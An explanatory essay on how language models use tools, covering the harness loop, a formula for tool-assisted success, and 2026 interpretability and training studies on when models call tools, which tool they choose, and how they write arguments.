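# Tool-calling skill in a language model's weights and the line between internal and external competence

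## How a language model uses a tool, and the line in question

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it cannot check today's weather, run a program or send an email. With tool calling, the model writes a request in an agreed format, other software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more text. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer page for one of its current models, lists ten tools that the model supports, including web search, a code interpreter and a command shell.

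When a model gets something right with a tool's help, part of the credit seems to belong to the model and part to the tool. The line between them is harder to draw than it looks, because the model had to learn how to use the tool.

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds to its input. Training sets them, and they don't change in ordinary use. The *context* is the text available to the model when it is used: instructions, the user's question, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier tool calls. A *tool* is a program outside the model that takes a request and returns a result. The *harness* (also called a scaffold) is the software around the model. It puts the tool descriptions into the context, detects and runs any tool request the model writes, and adds the result to the context.

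### One episode, from question to answer

OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models shows a complete example exchange as the model receives it. A user asks what the weather is like in SF. Before that question, the context contains a date, an instruction to use a friendly tone, and definitions of three functions. The definition of one function, `get_current_weather`, has a one-line description, a `location` argument (the city and state), and an optional `format` argument, which can be Celsius or Fahrenheit and defaults to Celsius.

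The model first writes a short note to the effect that it needs this function. Then it writes a message addressed to `functions.get_current_weather`, with this as its content:

```
{"location":"San Francisco"}
```

That is the tool call. The model ends it with a special marker, at which the harness stops generating text and acts. Up to this point nothing has happened except writing, and the model produced the call in the same way as it produces any other sentence. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on that company's Claude models, puts it flatly: the model "never runs anything on its own." The harness reads off the name and the argument, runs the weather function, and adds the result to the context:

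```
{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}
```

That is the tool return. The model then starts generating again, with its note, its call and the return in the context, and can reply that it is sunny in San Francisco and 20 degrees Celsius. On a harder task, it might write a second call instead, and the harness would repeat the loop until the model produced an ordinary answer or reached some limit.

Even this toy case leaves a fair amount to the model. The user typed "SF" and the call has "San Francisco". The return has no unit, and 20 means Celsius only because the call left out `format` and the definition, further up in the context, makes Celsius the default. A model that took the figure for Fahrenheit would report a freezing day on the strength of a perfectly correct return. (The sample call is not quite right either. The definition asks for city and state, and the state is missing. A fussier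 weather service might have sent back an error.)

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop formally. A tool has four parts: a name, documentation, a list of parameters, and an executable function. The model receives the first three as text, but not the function. It samples a continuation from a probability distribution conditioned on the user's question and the tool descriptions. If the continuation contains a call, the system runs the function on the arguments, and the model samples again, now also conditioned on the call and its result. The same weights determine the distribution both times. The tool therefore contributes only when the function runs, and the model samples text as usual before and after that.

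### The simple division and the objection to it

On a simple account, some abilities are in the weights and others are in the tool. The model can talk, the calculator can do sums, and together they can do both. Hallinan and colleagues start from a similar view when they write that tools expand what a model knows and can do beyond its learned parameters, or weights. The account is partly right, since training can't put this afternoon's temperature in San Francisco into the weights. It also suggests an easy way to measure the tool's contribution, which is to compare the model's performance with and without it.

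This way of thinking was especially natural when developers attached tools to a finished model. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) left the weights of Google's PaLM-540B unchanged and put a few worked examples in the context. Each example alternated between a thought, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and the text that came back. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained tool use into the weights. They had a model insert tool calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. Developers now train models on long tasks with many tools, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, OpenAI describes teaching two 2025 models how to use tools and how to reason about when to use them.

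If a model has to learn when to call a tool, what to send it and how to interpret the reply, that skill is in the model's weights. The difference between its scores with and without the tool then depends partly on that skill, so attributing the whole difference to the tool overstates the tool's contribution.

There is good evidence that the skill is real and varies widely between models. Schick and colleagues trained models of several sizes to use the same question-answering system, calculator and Wikipedia search. The tools barely changed the scores of models below about 775 million parameters, with the partial exception of the Wikipedia search, which the researchers suspect is easier to use. Larger models gained a lot. The calculator returns the same answer to a given sum whichever model uses it, so the difference must come from something other than the calculator.

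A much more recent experiment holds the model's size fixed and changes only its training. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 64 imitation apps, with over ten thousand functions between them, and generated tasks to carry out in them. They then trained smaller models on records of a stronger model completing those tasks. One of their tests was AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone-assistant jobs with 457 functions that the training had not included. On its harder set of tasks, with the same tools available before and after training, a model with 9 billion parameters improved from 26.4% to 77.0%. A model with 4 billion improved from 14.7% to 66.4%, higher than the 61.5% scored by a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family without this training.

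I would not read the whole of that gain as skill with tools in a narrow sense.

The models in this set-up act by writing short Python programs, and they learned from a stronger model's reasoning as well as its tool calls, so some of the improvement may come from better programming or planning. Training can also lower performance, as it did when the same 9-billion-parameter model fell to 20.8% after training on an older, simpler collection of tool-use examples.

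For a few common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic publishes fixed tool definitions and advises developers to use them in place of their own equivalents. Anthropic says, without giving figures, that Claude's training included thousands of successful runs with those exact definitions, so Claude calls them more reliably and recovers from errors better than it would with a custom tool "that does the same thing." The two tools have the same capabilities, but Claude does better with one of them because of what is in its weights.

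Compression experiments provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) stored models' weights at a lower precision of 4 bits per number. Tool use dropped by 1% to 3%, and accuracy in realistic applications dropped by 10% to 15%. Rounding the weights changed performance even though the tools stayed the same. But rounding also affects everything else the model has learned, so the result cannot isolate a tool-calling skill.

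Calling some tools probably takes little skill, so the simple division between the model's competence and the tool's roughly holds for them. Similarly, a person using a calculator has to learn which buttons to press, but the calculator does the arithmetic. The division is much less clear for a search engine or a code interpreter, because the model has to write the query or the program, and writing the program may be most of the problem.

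### Four skills and a formula

The learned part of tool use consists of four skills. The model has to decide whether to call a tool. It has to choose the right tool and write a call that requests what it needs. It has to read the result, including noticing errors. For example, one sample return in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* is an error message saying that the weather service is unavailable, and the useful response is to tell the user so. On longer tasks, the model also has to chain calls, using the result of one to decide on the next. A model can have the first three skills without the fourth. Schick and colleagues report that Toolformer could not chain calls, because they had generated the calls in its training data independently of each other.

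For a task that needs at most one call, a little arithmetic shows how the first three skills combine with the tool. Let *c* be the chance that the model makes a call, *s* the chance that the call is the right one, *r* the chance that the tool then returns a correct result, and *u* the chance that the model uses that result correctly. Let *a* be the model's unaided accuracy, meaning how often it is right when it answers without the tool. Then

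chance of success = *c·s·r·u* + (1 − *c*)·*a*

The first term covers the cases where the model calls a tool, in which every later step must also succeed. The second covers the cases where the model answers without one.

In an invented example, the model calls the tool nine times in ten (*c* = 0.9), writes the right call four times in five (*s* = 0.8), has a tool that never errs (*r* = 1), uses the result correctly nine times in ten (*u* = 0.9), and succeeds without the tool one time in twenty (*a* = 0.05). The first term is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.648, the second is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the total is 0.653. The model and tool together therefore fail about a third of the time, and the model causes all of those failures.

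If *s* is zero, so that the model always sends the wrong request, the first term vanishes and success falls to 0.005. The same happens if *u* is zero. Even with a perfect tool, the model then does worse than the 0.05 it would have scored by ignoring the tool. A strong model can also do worse by calling. If unaided accuracy is 0.9 and the other numbers keep their original values, the total is 0.738, compared with 0.9 if the model never calls. Calling raises accuracy only where *s·r·u* is greater than *a*, which is why deciding whether to call counts as a skill, unlike a habit of always calling.

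The formula is a simplification, mainly because it treats the factors as independent. If a model calls a tool mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong, the remaining questions are easier, so the *a* in the second term should be higher than the model's unaided accuracy on all questions. Toolformer's results on T-REx, a set of short statements with a missing fact, show the size of this effect. The model called a tool on 40.3% of the examples and got 53.0% of those right. It got 44.3% of the rest right, but only 34.9% of the whole set when it could not call tools. With *s·r·u* set to 53.0% and *a* to 44.3%, the formula gives 47.8%, the score that Schick and colleagues measured. With *a* set to 34.9%, it gives about 42%. The difference of five or six points comes from the model's choice of when to call a tool.

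The other factors are also hard to separate. A model can recover from a bad call: Anthropic reports that Claude will retry an invalid request two or three times with corrections, and a model that gets an error back may answer without the tool. Both *s* and *u* also depend on more than the weights. Hallinan and colleagues built their benchmark around tools with missing or vague descriptions, where a model may choose badly because the context lacks information it could get only by trying the tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to have ordinary code fill in any argument they already know, such as an order number, which raises *s* without changing the weights.

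This matters for judging both what a model can do and what training has shaped. Suppose a tester runs the model from the worked example with its tool switched off, records 5%, and concludes that the model cannot do the task. Someone else connects the tool and gets 65%. The weights are the same in both runs, so the skills that account for the jump were there during the first test, but the model had no tool to call. The smallest Toolformer models show that it would also be wrong to credit the 65% to the tool alone and expect any model with the same tool to match it. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks with tools also shapes when it calls them, what it sends them and how far it relies on the results. A safety test that looks only at what the model writes without tools can miss all three.

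## Deciding whether to call a tool

In many models, a single token (one of the word-sized pieces in which a language model writes text) determines whether the model calls a tool. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, starts every tool call with a special marker. When it runs without a written reasoning stage, its first token is that marker if it is going to call a tool and an ordinary word if it is going to answer. The chance of a call, *c* in the formula above, is then the probability the model gives the marker. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this to trace the decision through the model's layers.

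### One verb and one vector

Gong and colleagues found that changing one verb in a request can determine whether Qwen3-8B calls a tool. They gave the model coding tasks and one tool, which writes files. The model called the tool when a request began "Save the function body in solve.py" but replied in text when "Explore" replaced "Save". They assembled 500 such pairs of requests, using five verbs that ask for action (add, build, complete, save, write) and five that ask for analysis (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study), and set 200 pairs aside for testing. They kept only pairs where the verb changed the decision, so the 500 pairs don't show how often changing one verb has this effect.

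The researchers next used activation patching. At each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, every token in the context has a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer updates. The researchers ran the model on the "Save" prompt and stored the activations. Then they ran it on the "Explore" prompt, replaced the activations at one layer and one token with the stored ones, and let the remaining layers run. If the model then opened a tool call, the information that determines whether it calls a tool must have reached that token by that layer. In the early layers the swap worked at the verb, and in later layers it worked at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its first word. At layer 24, a swap at that last token produced a tool call on every held-out analysis prompt.

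Averaging the difference between the two sets of activations at that spot, over the other 300 pairs, gave a list of numbers called the *tool-call vector*. Adding it to the activations on analysis prompts raised the call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on action prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. This kind of intervention, called *steering*, doesn't change the weights. In a separate check, random vectors of the same size turned 18.7% of analysis prompts into calls, so a large enough change to the activations at layer 24 has some effect in any direction, but a much smaller one than the tool-call vector has.

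Steering alone can't show that the model relies on this vector when nobody interferes. A swap experiment by Gong and colleagues provides further evidence. On analysis prompts, they replaced the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 20 to 23 with the output from the matching action prompts, and calls rose from 3% to 95%. When they then restored only the original amount of the tool-call vector at layer 24 and left everything else swapped, calls fell to zero. When they instead restored everything except that amount, the model called a tool 99.5% of the time. At least on these prompts, the decision depends almost entirely on the amount of this one vector.

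The vector also works outside coding, though less completely in realistic conditions. Scaled separately for each new setting, it flipped every decision in tests with web search, database queries and email. A harder test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, at points where the context already held between 5,385 and 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls, compared with 1.5% and 0% for random vectors. Across six other models, each with its own vector, suppression ranged from 61.3% to 97.0% and induction from 7.5% to 92.0%. In long conversations that already include calls, the vector therefore strongly affects the decision but does not fully determine it. The models are also fairly small, the largest having 24 billion parameters, and the measurements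 stop at the first token, so they show whether a model starts a call but not how good the call is.

### The context as a third place

Gong and colleagues found that the model's tendency to call a tool is mostly present before the request arrives, rather than created by a verb like "write", and that analysis verbs reduce it. Neutral verbs such as "consider" and "handle" already gave an 85% chance of a call. The researchers also broke the feed-forward blocks of layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 simpler components and switched off the five that most strongly suppressed calls. The call rate on the same analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they instead switched off randomly chosen suppressing components from the same layers, the rate was 2.5%.

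To find where the push comes from, they split the fixed part of the prompt into role instructions, a tool schema (the tool's name, description and arguments) and a format template, which shows how to write a call. The table gives the average probability, over 200 held-out tasks, that Qwen3-8B opens with a tool call.

| Text in the context besides the request | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
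| Role instructions, schema and format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| No format template | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| No tool schema | 95% | 41% |
| Schema replaced by neutral text of equal length | 73% | 16% |
| Format template alone | 100% | 99.5% |

The format template makes the model tend to call tools. With the template alone, the model opens a call for almost any request, even though the context names no tools. Adding the schema makes this tendency depend on the request, and the extra length explains only part of that effect. A task must also be present, since greetings and unrelated questions drew no calls even with the full prompt.

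Another test used the same verbs with a different tool. When Qwen3-8B had a file-writing tool, it called the tool for 100% of "Write" requests and 4% of "Review" requests. When it had a tool for submitting reviews instead, it called the tool for 34% of "Write" requests and 100% of "Review" requests. So the model has learned some way of comparing a request with the available tools, rather than simply learning that "review" means a text reply. This ability shows only when the context contains both the request and the tools.

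These results are hard to explain if competence is divided only between the weights and the tool. The weights were identical in every row of the table, and no tool ran in any of these tests, since they end at the first token. The whole difference between a call rate near 100% and one near zero came from the context. The context had this effect only in combination with the weights, because a format template leads to a call only if training has given the model a response to text of that kind. The context is therefore a third factor to consider when explaining a success or a failure. A call rate describes a model with a particular prompt, so rewriting the format template or renaming a tool may change what is being measured.

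### Is there a stable direction for tool use?

Researchers can often steer a model towards a sentiment or a refusal by adding one vector to its activations. The usual explanation is that training has given the concept a consistent direction in the activations. Tools are a less obvious case, because a particular tool may be new to the model when it appears in the context. Two papers from one group, a month apart, reach different conclusions.

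In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (July 2026), Chen, Siu and colleagues had five models write a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search" before each step. They built a vector for each tool from the difference between the activations at the "Reasoning" heading and at that tool's heading. Steering with these vectors worked. On maths problems, Mistral-7B's calls fell from 3.90 to 0.56 per problem, while its already low accuracy slipped from 13.3% to 11.8%. But the activations at tool steps did not line up neatly with the vectors, and often fell into two groups pointing in opposite directions along them. In Llama-3.1-70B, a simple classifier could tell "Code" headings from "Reasoning" headings perfectly, yet steering along the classifier's direction left 1.235 calls per problem, against 0.235 with the original vector. Chen and colleagues suggest that these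 irregularities arise because tools exist only in the context and have no direct encoding in the weights.

In August the same group published *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026). They offered models a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter together, and ranked a few thousand questions by how strongly the model leaned towards calling any tool. They then subtracted the average activations of the lowest-ranked questions from those of the highest-ranked to get a single steering direction. Varying the strength and sign of the steering moved call rates between 0% and 100% in four models, and between 0% and 82% in the fifth, Qwen3-4B. The same direction also suppressed calls to six tools that hadn't been used to find it, and for five of the six it did so more strongly than a vector made from that tool's own questions.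 On obscure trivia questions with live search, steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two vectors were made. A vector built from one tool's headings includes features specific to that tool and its headings. Pooling three tools averages out much of this and leaves what they share. The July paper also cites the modest similarity between its vectors for different tools, which ranges from 0.32 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This is weak evidence either way, because each vector is the "Reasoning" activations minus another set of activations, and the shared term alone would give a similarity of about 0.5 if the activations were otherwise unrelated and equal in size.

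The argument about the context also seems to run together a particular tool and tool calling in general. A new weather service has no place in the weights, but the marker that opens a call does, and so does the response to a format template. It is no great surprise if opening a call has a stable direction while the things that move the model along it vary with the tool and the prompt. The direction isn't everything, though. When Chen and colleagues forced its amount to the same value on every question, instead of adding to whatever was there, Gemma-4-E4B's call rate still ran from 1% to 100%, but Qwen3-4B's reached only 16%. Some of what decides the matter in Qwen3-4B must lie elsewhere in the activations. (Steering a model from one named tool to another is a separate problem, which belongs with choosing the tool.)

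### Do models call when they need to?

Even when a model's call rate is easy to control, the model may call tools on the wrong problems. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 models, using GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with a Python interpreter as the tool. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without the tool. Problems it solved at least half the time counted as simple for that model, and the rest as complex. The model then tried again with the interpreter available but optional.

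The models made an average of 0.93 calls per simple problem, and hardly more on complex ones. The six models tested through commercial interfaces, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged 0.53 calls on simple problems and 0.58 on complex ones. Having the tool lowered this group's accuracy on simple problems from 93.2% to 86.4%, and raised it on complex problems from 16.4% to 46.0%. The effect on simple problems varied widely by model, with Llama-3.2-3B dropping from 88.6% to 39.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 gaining about two points.

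Some of this gap may be an artefact. If the same eight attempts were used both to sort the problems and to measure unaided accuracy, as the description suggests, lucky runs inflate the baseline for simple problems and unlucky ones deflate it for complex problems. This might explain a fall of a couple of points, but not one of 49. The longer prompt that comes with a tool could also lower accuracy, apart from any effect of the calls. GLM-4.6 made only 9 calls per hundred simple problems but lost 5 points of accuracy. If the calls were the only cause, more than half of them must have led to a wrong answer on a problem the model would otherwise have got right.

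Zeng and colleagues then made a finer estimate of what a model can do without tools. For each problem in GSM8K and two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, they drew 1,024 answers without tools and took the share that were correct, which they call avg@1024. Calls did not become rarer as this share rose, so the models were not calling according to need. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems where its share was above 0.9, but often made none where it was below 0.2. Using the tool lowered its accuracy once the share passed about 0.8.

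The estimate has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. It covers one tool and one subject. It doesn't establish how often a model must solve a problem unaided before a call becomes unjustified, so they rely on the weaker principle that more unaided ability should go with fewer calls. They also count a problem as within a model's ability if even one of the 1,024 answers is right, which is too generous for the AIME. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Competence, in the sense of a stable ability, requires more than one correct answer. This has little effect on the main finding, which rests on problems that the model nearly always solves.

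A model that can usually answer correctly without a tool may still be right to call one. By the formula above, a model that is right 90% of the time should call a tool that would make it right 97% of the time, if calls carry no penalty. Training often imposes none, since reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives a correct answer the same reward after ten calls as after none. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Further training that deducted 0.05 from the reward for each call cut the average across three benchmarks from 5.1 to 1.7 calls, with accuracy about one point lower. For a 32-billion-parameter model, calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and accuracy rose by about a point. Much of what looks like poor judgement about when to call a tool may therefore be an accurate response to what training rewarded.

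### A signal that the model does not use

Zeng and colleagues' second explanation is that models misjudge their own knowledge. Their evidence is about behaviour, so it is equally consistent with models having usable information about their own limits but failing to act on it.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the activations of six models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, contain information about whether a task needs a tool. They labelled each task by whether the model failed it without tools, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations at the end of the prompt. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked the first higher 89% to 96% of the time. The models themselves were much less selective about calling tools. The smallest, for example,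 made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks.

Asking models to call tools less often didn't help much. When Sun and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive, it also dropped calls that it needed, and each avoided call lowered accuracy about 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Requiring models to reason first about whether they needed a tool lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model described calling a tool but never wrote a valid call. Letting the probe choose the opening sentence of the reply, such as a statement that the model can solve the task directly, worked better. Across the models, this removed 38% of calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

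Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, set a stricter standard. They ran each of four small models ten times per question without tools, and counted a tool as needed if any of the ten answers was wrong. The models' decisions to call a tool or not differed from this standard on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. "Overuse" describes only some of these errors, because even a single model could both make needless calls and miss needed ones. Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and missed needed ones on 3.5%, while on factual questions it made needless calls on 13.2% and missed needed ones on 17.9%.

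Cheng and colleagues found one direction inside the models that tracked whether a tool was needed and another that tracked whether the model called one. In the late layers at the last token, where the first word of the reply is determined, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so a shift along one hardly affected the other. In most errors, the probe had correctly classified whether a tool was needed, but the model acted otherwise. Forcing Qwen3-8B to follow the probe cut disagreements from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions.

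Whether this amounts to the model "knowing" that it needs help is less clear than these papers' titles suggest. A probe learns from labelled examples and will use anything that predicts the label. In arithmetic, long expressions are hard, so the probe may just be detecting the expression's length. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point, and their probes did worse on factual questions, where difficulty is rarely apparent from the wording. Sun and colleagues' probes still scored well within each level of difficulty, which counts against the simplest version of this worry, though a probe could also learn which kinds of task the model tends to fail. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), probes for whether the next step required a tool were right on about 75% of test steps for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma, with many false positives and false negatives.

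In the August steering paper, Chen and colleagues found that without steering, Qwen3-4B was about equally unlikely to search whether a trivia question concerned a famous subject or an obscure one. When they added the same vector to every question, the new searches were mostly for questions about obscure subjects, where the model was more likely to be wrong. Because the vector was the same each time, the selectivity must have come from the model's own activations. These activations contain information that distinguishes familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, but the model makes little use of it in ordinary decoding.

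### Training calls to match unaided ability

Several groups trained models in 2026 to close this gap. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) changed how reinforcement learning assigns credit. It trained a critic alongside the model to estimate, from the context so far, the chance of a correct final answer. Each stretch of an episode is credited with the change it makes to that estimate. A search that finds a missing fact therefore earns credit, while a search for something the model could already answer earns little or none, even if the final answer is right. Because the critic learns from the model's own attempts, its estimate reflects what this model can do. At 7 billion parameters, the trained model used tools 53% less often than a standard reinforcement-learning baseline on questions it could answer unaided, and was 9.8 points more accurate on them, with no explicit penalty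 for tool calls.

These studies differ in what they count as answerable unaided. Kumar and colleagues require at least one correct answer in five unaided attempts, while Cheng and colleagues require ten out of ten. If a model gets a question right half the time, with independent attempts, the first rule would call it answerable about 97% of the time and the second about once in a thousand. A search on that question would usually count as needless in the first study and justified in the second, so their rates of needless calling can't be compared directly. Results under the second rule also depend on the number of attempts. On arithmetic, the average share of problems that needed a tool rose from 26.2% with five runs to 34.7% with fifteen.

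Comparing attempts with and without the tool avoids part of this difficulty. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) trains the model toward a correct attempt with no calls when it can answer a question without tools, and toward the correct attempt with the fewest calls when it can answer only with them.

In *CoBRA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure the difference more explicitly. They made two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that never searches and one that always does, ran both on the same questions, and scored each answer for correctness minus a penalty for searching. They used the cases where one version clearly scored higher as the first training examples. They then applied reinforcement learning, mainly to the unclear cases, and had the model try each question with and without searching. The resulting model made 20.1%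 fewer search calls than Search-R1-3B, an earlier model trained to search, on the kinds of question it had trained on, and 22.2% fewer on other kinds. It also scored higher on a measure combining accuracy and number of calls.

This difference is close to the quantity in the formula, since it compares success with a call to success without one. It also depends on the tool. Zou and colleagues' search tool returned passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so their model learned when searching that copy was worth the penalty for a call. Calls would be worth the penalty on more questions with a better search engine and on fewer with a worse one, but the model's calling habits would not change without further training.

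## Choosing the tool and writing the call

Once a model has opened a tool call, it has to name one of the tools in its context and fill in the arguments. In the formula above, *s* is the chance that it gets both right. The model mainly has to decide the tool's name and the argument values, because the rest of the call is fixed or nearly so. *ToolSpec* (2026), a study of how to generate calls faster, identifies the parts of the format that are fixed, such as quotation marks and the word "parameters", and notes that the argument names come from a short list in the chosen tool's schema.

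### Tool vectors

In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's choice of tool in its activations before it writes the tool's name. They gave each model a list of 15 invented tools, such as `get_weather`, `send_email` and `calculate`, followed by a request. They also wrote the opening of the call, so that the model's next word had to be a tool name. For each tool, they ran two example requests, recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, and averaged them to get that tool's *tool vector*.

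To predict which tool a new request needs, they checked which tool vector its activations most resembled. To switch the model from one tool to another, they changed the activations at that last token once, and then let the model write normally:

new activations = old activations + 0.7 × (vector of the target tool − vector of the original tool)

They tested this on all 210 ordered pairs of tools, with requests not used to build the vectors. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering at the last layer made the model name the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named it in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs in the models tested.

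The upper figure is close to the most this method could achieve. Steering at the last layer affects only the first token of the name, and four of the 15 names begin with the token `get`. After writing `get`, the model finishes the name from a context that still contains the original request. Steering therefore can't make the 12 switches among those four tools. It can switch a request for any of the other 11 tools to only one of the four, which rules out another 33 switches. The remaining 165 are 79% of the total, and the three best models made 161 to 163 of them.

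### The choice before the name

The added vector might cause these switches just by raising the score of the target name's first token, which would reveal nothing about how the model chooses. To test this, Wu and colleagues built a second vector for each pair from the output weights that set those scores, and compared the two kinds of vector at different depths. In one run on Qwen3-4B, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the tool vectors switched 46% of pairs and the score-raising vectors switched none. At the last layer, the tool vectors switched 67% and the score-raising vectors switched 78%.

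They also removed from the steering vector everything that lined up with the output weights of the 15 names, then scaled the remainder to the original vector's length. At the middle layers where the tool vectors had their largest advantage, the remainder kept 92% to 100% of the effect. At the last layer, it switched at most 2 of 210 pairs. In the three models they tested this way, part of the choice of tool is therefore present before the model prepares a particular word. The steering vector captures only part of the choice, because when they copied the whole difference between two requests' activations from one run into another, the component along that vector accounted for 30% to 84% of the effect, depending on the model and layer.

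The vectors also distinguish poorly between similar tools. Steering never turned a call to `send_email` into a call to `send_message`. On a list of 15 real web services, three in each of five domains such as finance, steering moved nearly every call to the right domain but only 23% to 37% to the right service. If the vector selected only the domain and something else selected among its three services, about one in three calls would reach the right service. A vector built only from domain averages gave the same hits and misses on the three models checked, which supports this explanation.

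The first-token limit may again explain some of this, since the services in a domain share a first token and both email tools begin with "send". On MetaTool, a benchmark where each request comes with ten similar tools, steering still switched 64% to 68% of calls, though only 47% to 57% for the most similar third of pairs.

### Which stage of training builds the skill?

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a *base model*, and then train it to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues compared the two versions on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of single tool calls.

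| Model | Right tool read from activations | Right tool written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 75% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 74% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 82% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 53% | 90% |

The base models' activations may represent no more than the topic of a request. A sentence encoder, a small network that converts a sentence into numbers reflecting its meaning, did about as well as the base models, identifying the right tool 81% of the time from the request without any list of tools. Any system that represents the topic of a request about rain in Tokyo will place it near other weather requests. The base models' results therefore don't establish that text prediction teaches a model which tool a request needs and that later training only teaches it to act on this.

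Differences in topic can't fully explain why steering changes which tool the instruction-tuned models choose. Even when all the tools concerned airline bookings, steering switched the choice for 52% of pairs on Gemma 3 4B and 44% on Qwen3-4B. But these tests don't show when the models learned to choose tools.

The base version of Qwen3-4B named the right tool 58% of the time, and 80% when the researchers supplied the opening of the answer. The same help made no difference for the Gemma base models. So some base models can already write calls, perhaps because their training text contained many of them. Wu and colleagues leave open which stage of training builds the mechanism, and their evidence doesn't settle the question.

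The name of a training stage is a poor guide too. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that was trained on about 6 billion tokens in a dedicated tool-use phase. Where a call should begin, the model gave the opening marker a probability of roughly one in ten thousand or less, and it wrote no well-formed calls in repeated tests on a handful of its own training examples. A 600-million-parameter model wrote a valid call on all six examples. Its arguments were sensible but differed from those in the training data, which suggests it had learned the general form of a call instead of memorising answers.

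### Filling in the arguments

When steering changes the tool name, the arguments often change to match. Wu and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B to set an alarm for 7 am and steered it towards the stock-price tool. The model wrote "AAPL", Apple's ticker symbol, in the `ticker` field.

Writing the target tool's name into the prompt gave arguments that fitted its schema about as often as steering did (70% of the time in both cases on Gemma), so the arguments seem to follow from the name, whether prompting or steering produced it. Familiar argument names also help. When the researchers replaced names like `ticker` with `p1` and `p2`, the share of calls that fitted the schema fell from 70% to 10% on Gemma, from 27% to 0% on Qwen3-4B and from 53% to 30% on Llama 3.1 8B.

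### A program and a query

For some tools the argument is one word copied from the request. For a code interpreter it is a whole program. Suppose a user asks how many ways there are to make a dollar from coins of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 cents. A model with a Python interpreter might send this:

```
ways = [1] + [0] * 100
for coin in (1, 5, 10, 25, 50):
    for total in range(coin, 101):
        ways[total] += ways[total - coin]
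print(ways[100])
```

The list `ways` stores the number of ways to make each total from 0 to 100 cents. `ways[0]` starts at 1, because there is one way to make nothing, and every other entry starts at 0. The program then takes the coins one at a time. For each total `t` that is at least the coin's value `c`, it adds `ways[t - c]` to `ways[t]`. After the last coin, `ways[100]` is 292, and the interpreter returns that number.

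The interpreter contributed 414 correct additions, but the model supplied the idea of building up from smaller totals and the order of the loops, which is easy to get wrong. If the loops were reversed (with a check that the coin is no larger than the total), the program would count a nickel followed by five pennies and five pennies followed by a nickel as different ways to make ten cents, and it would give 9 instead of 4. The interpreter would run that version without reporting an error.

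A lookup divides the work between model and tool differently. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, built a test environment from map data for Beijing and replaced every place name and phone number with a random string. In their sample exchange, a user gives the phone number 00001433 and asks where the place is. The model sends that number to `caller_id_lookup`, which returns the name "sqtdfxvz". The model chose the tool and copied eight digits correctly, and the tool supplied the name, which the model could not have worked out by reasoning.

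The difference would be clear if the tool broke down just after the model sent its call. Someone who found the coin program could finish the job with a pencil in an hour or so, while someone who found the phone number would have learned nothing about the place.

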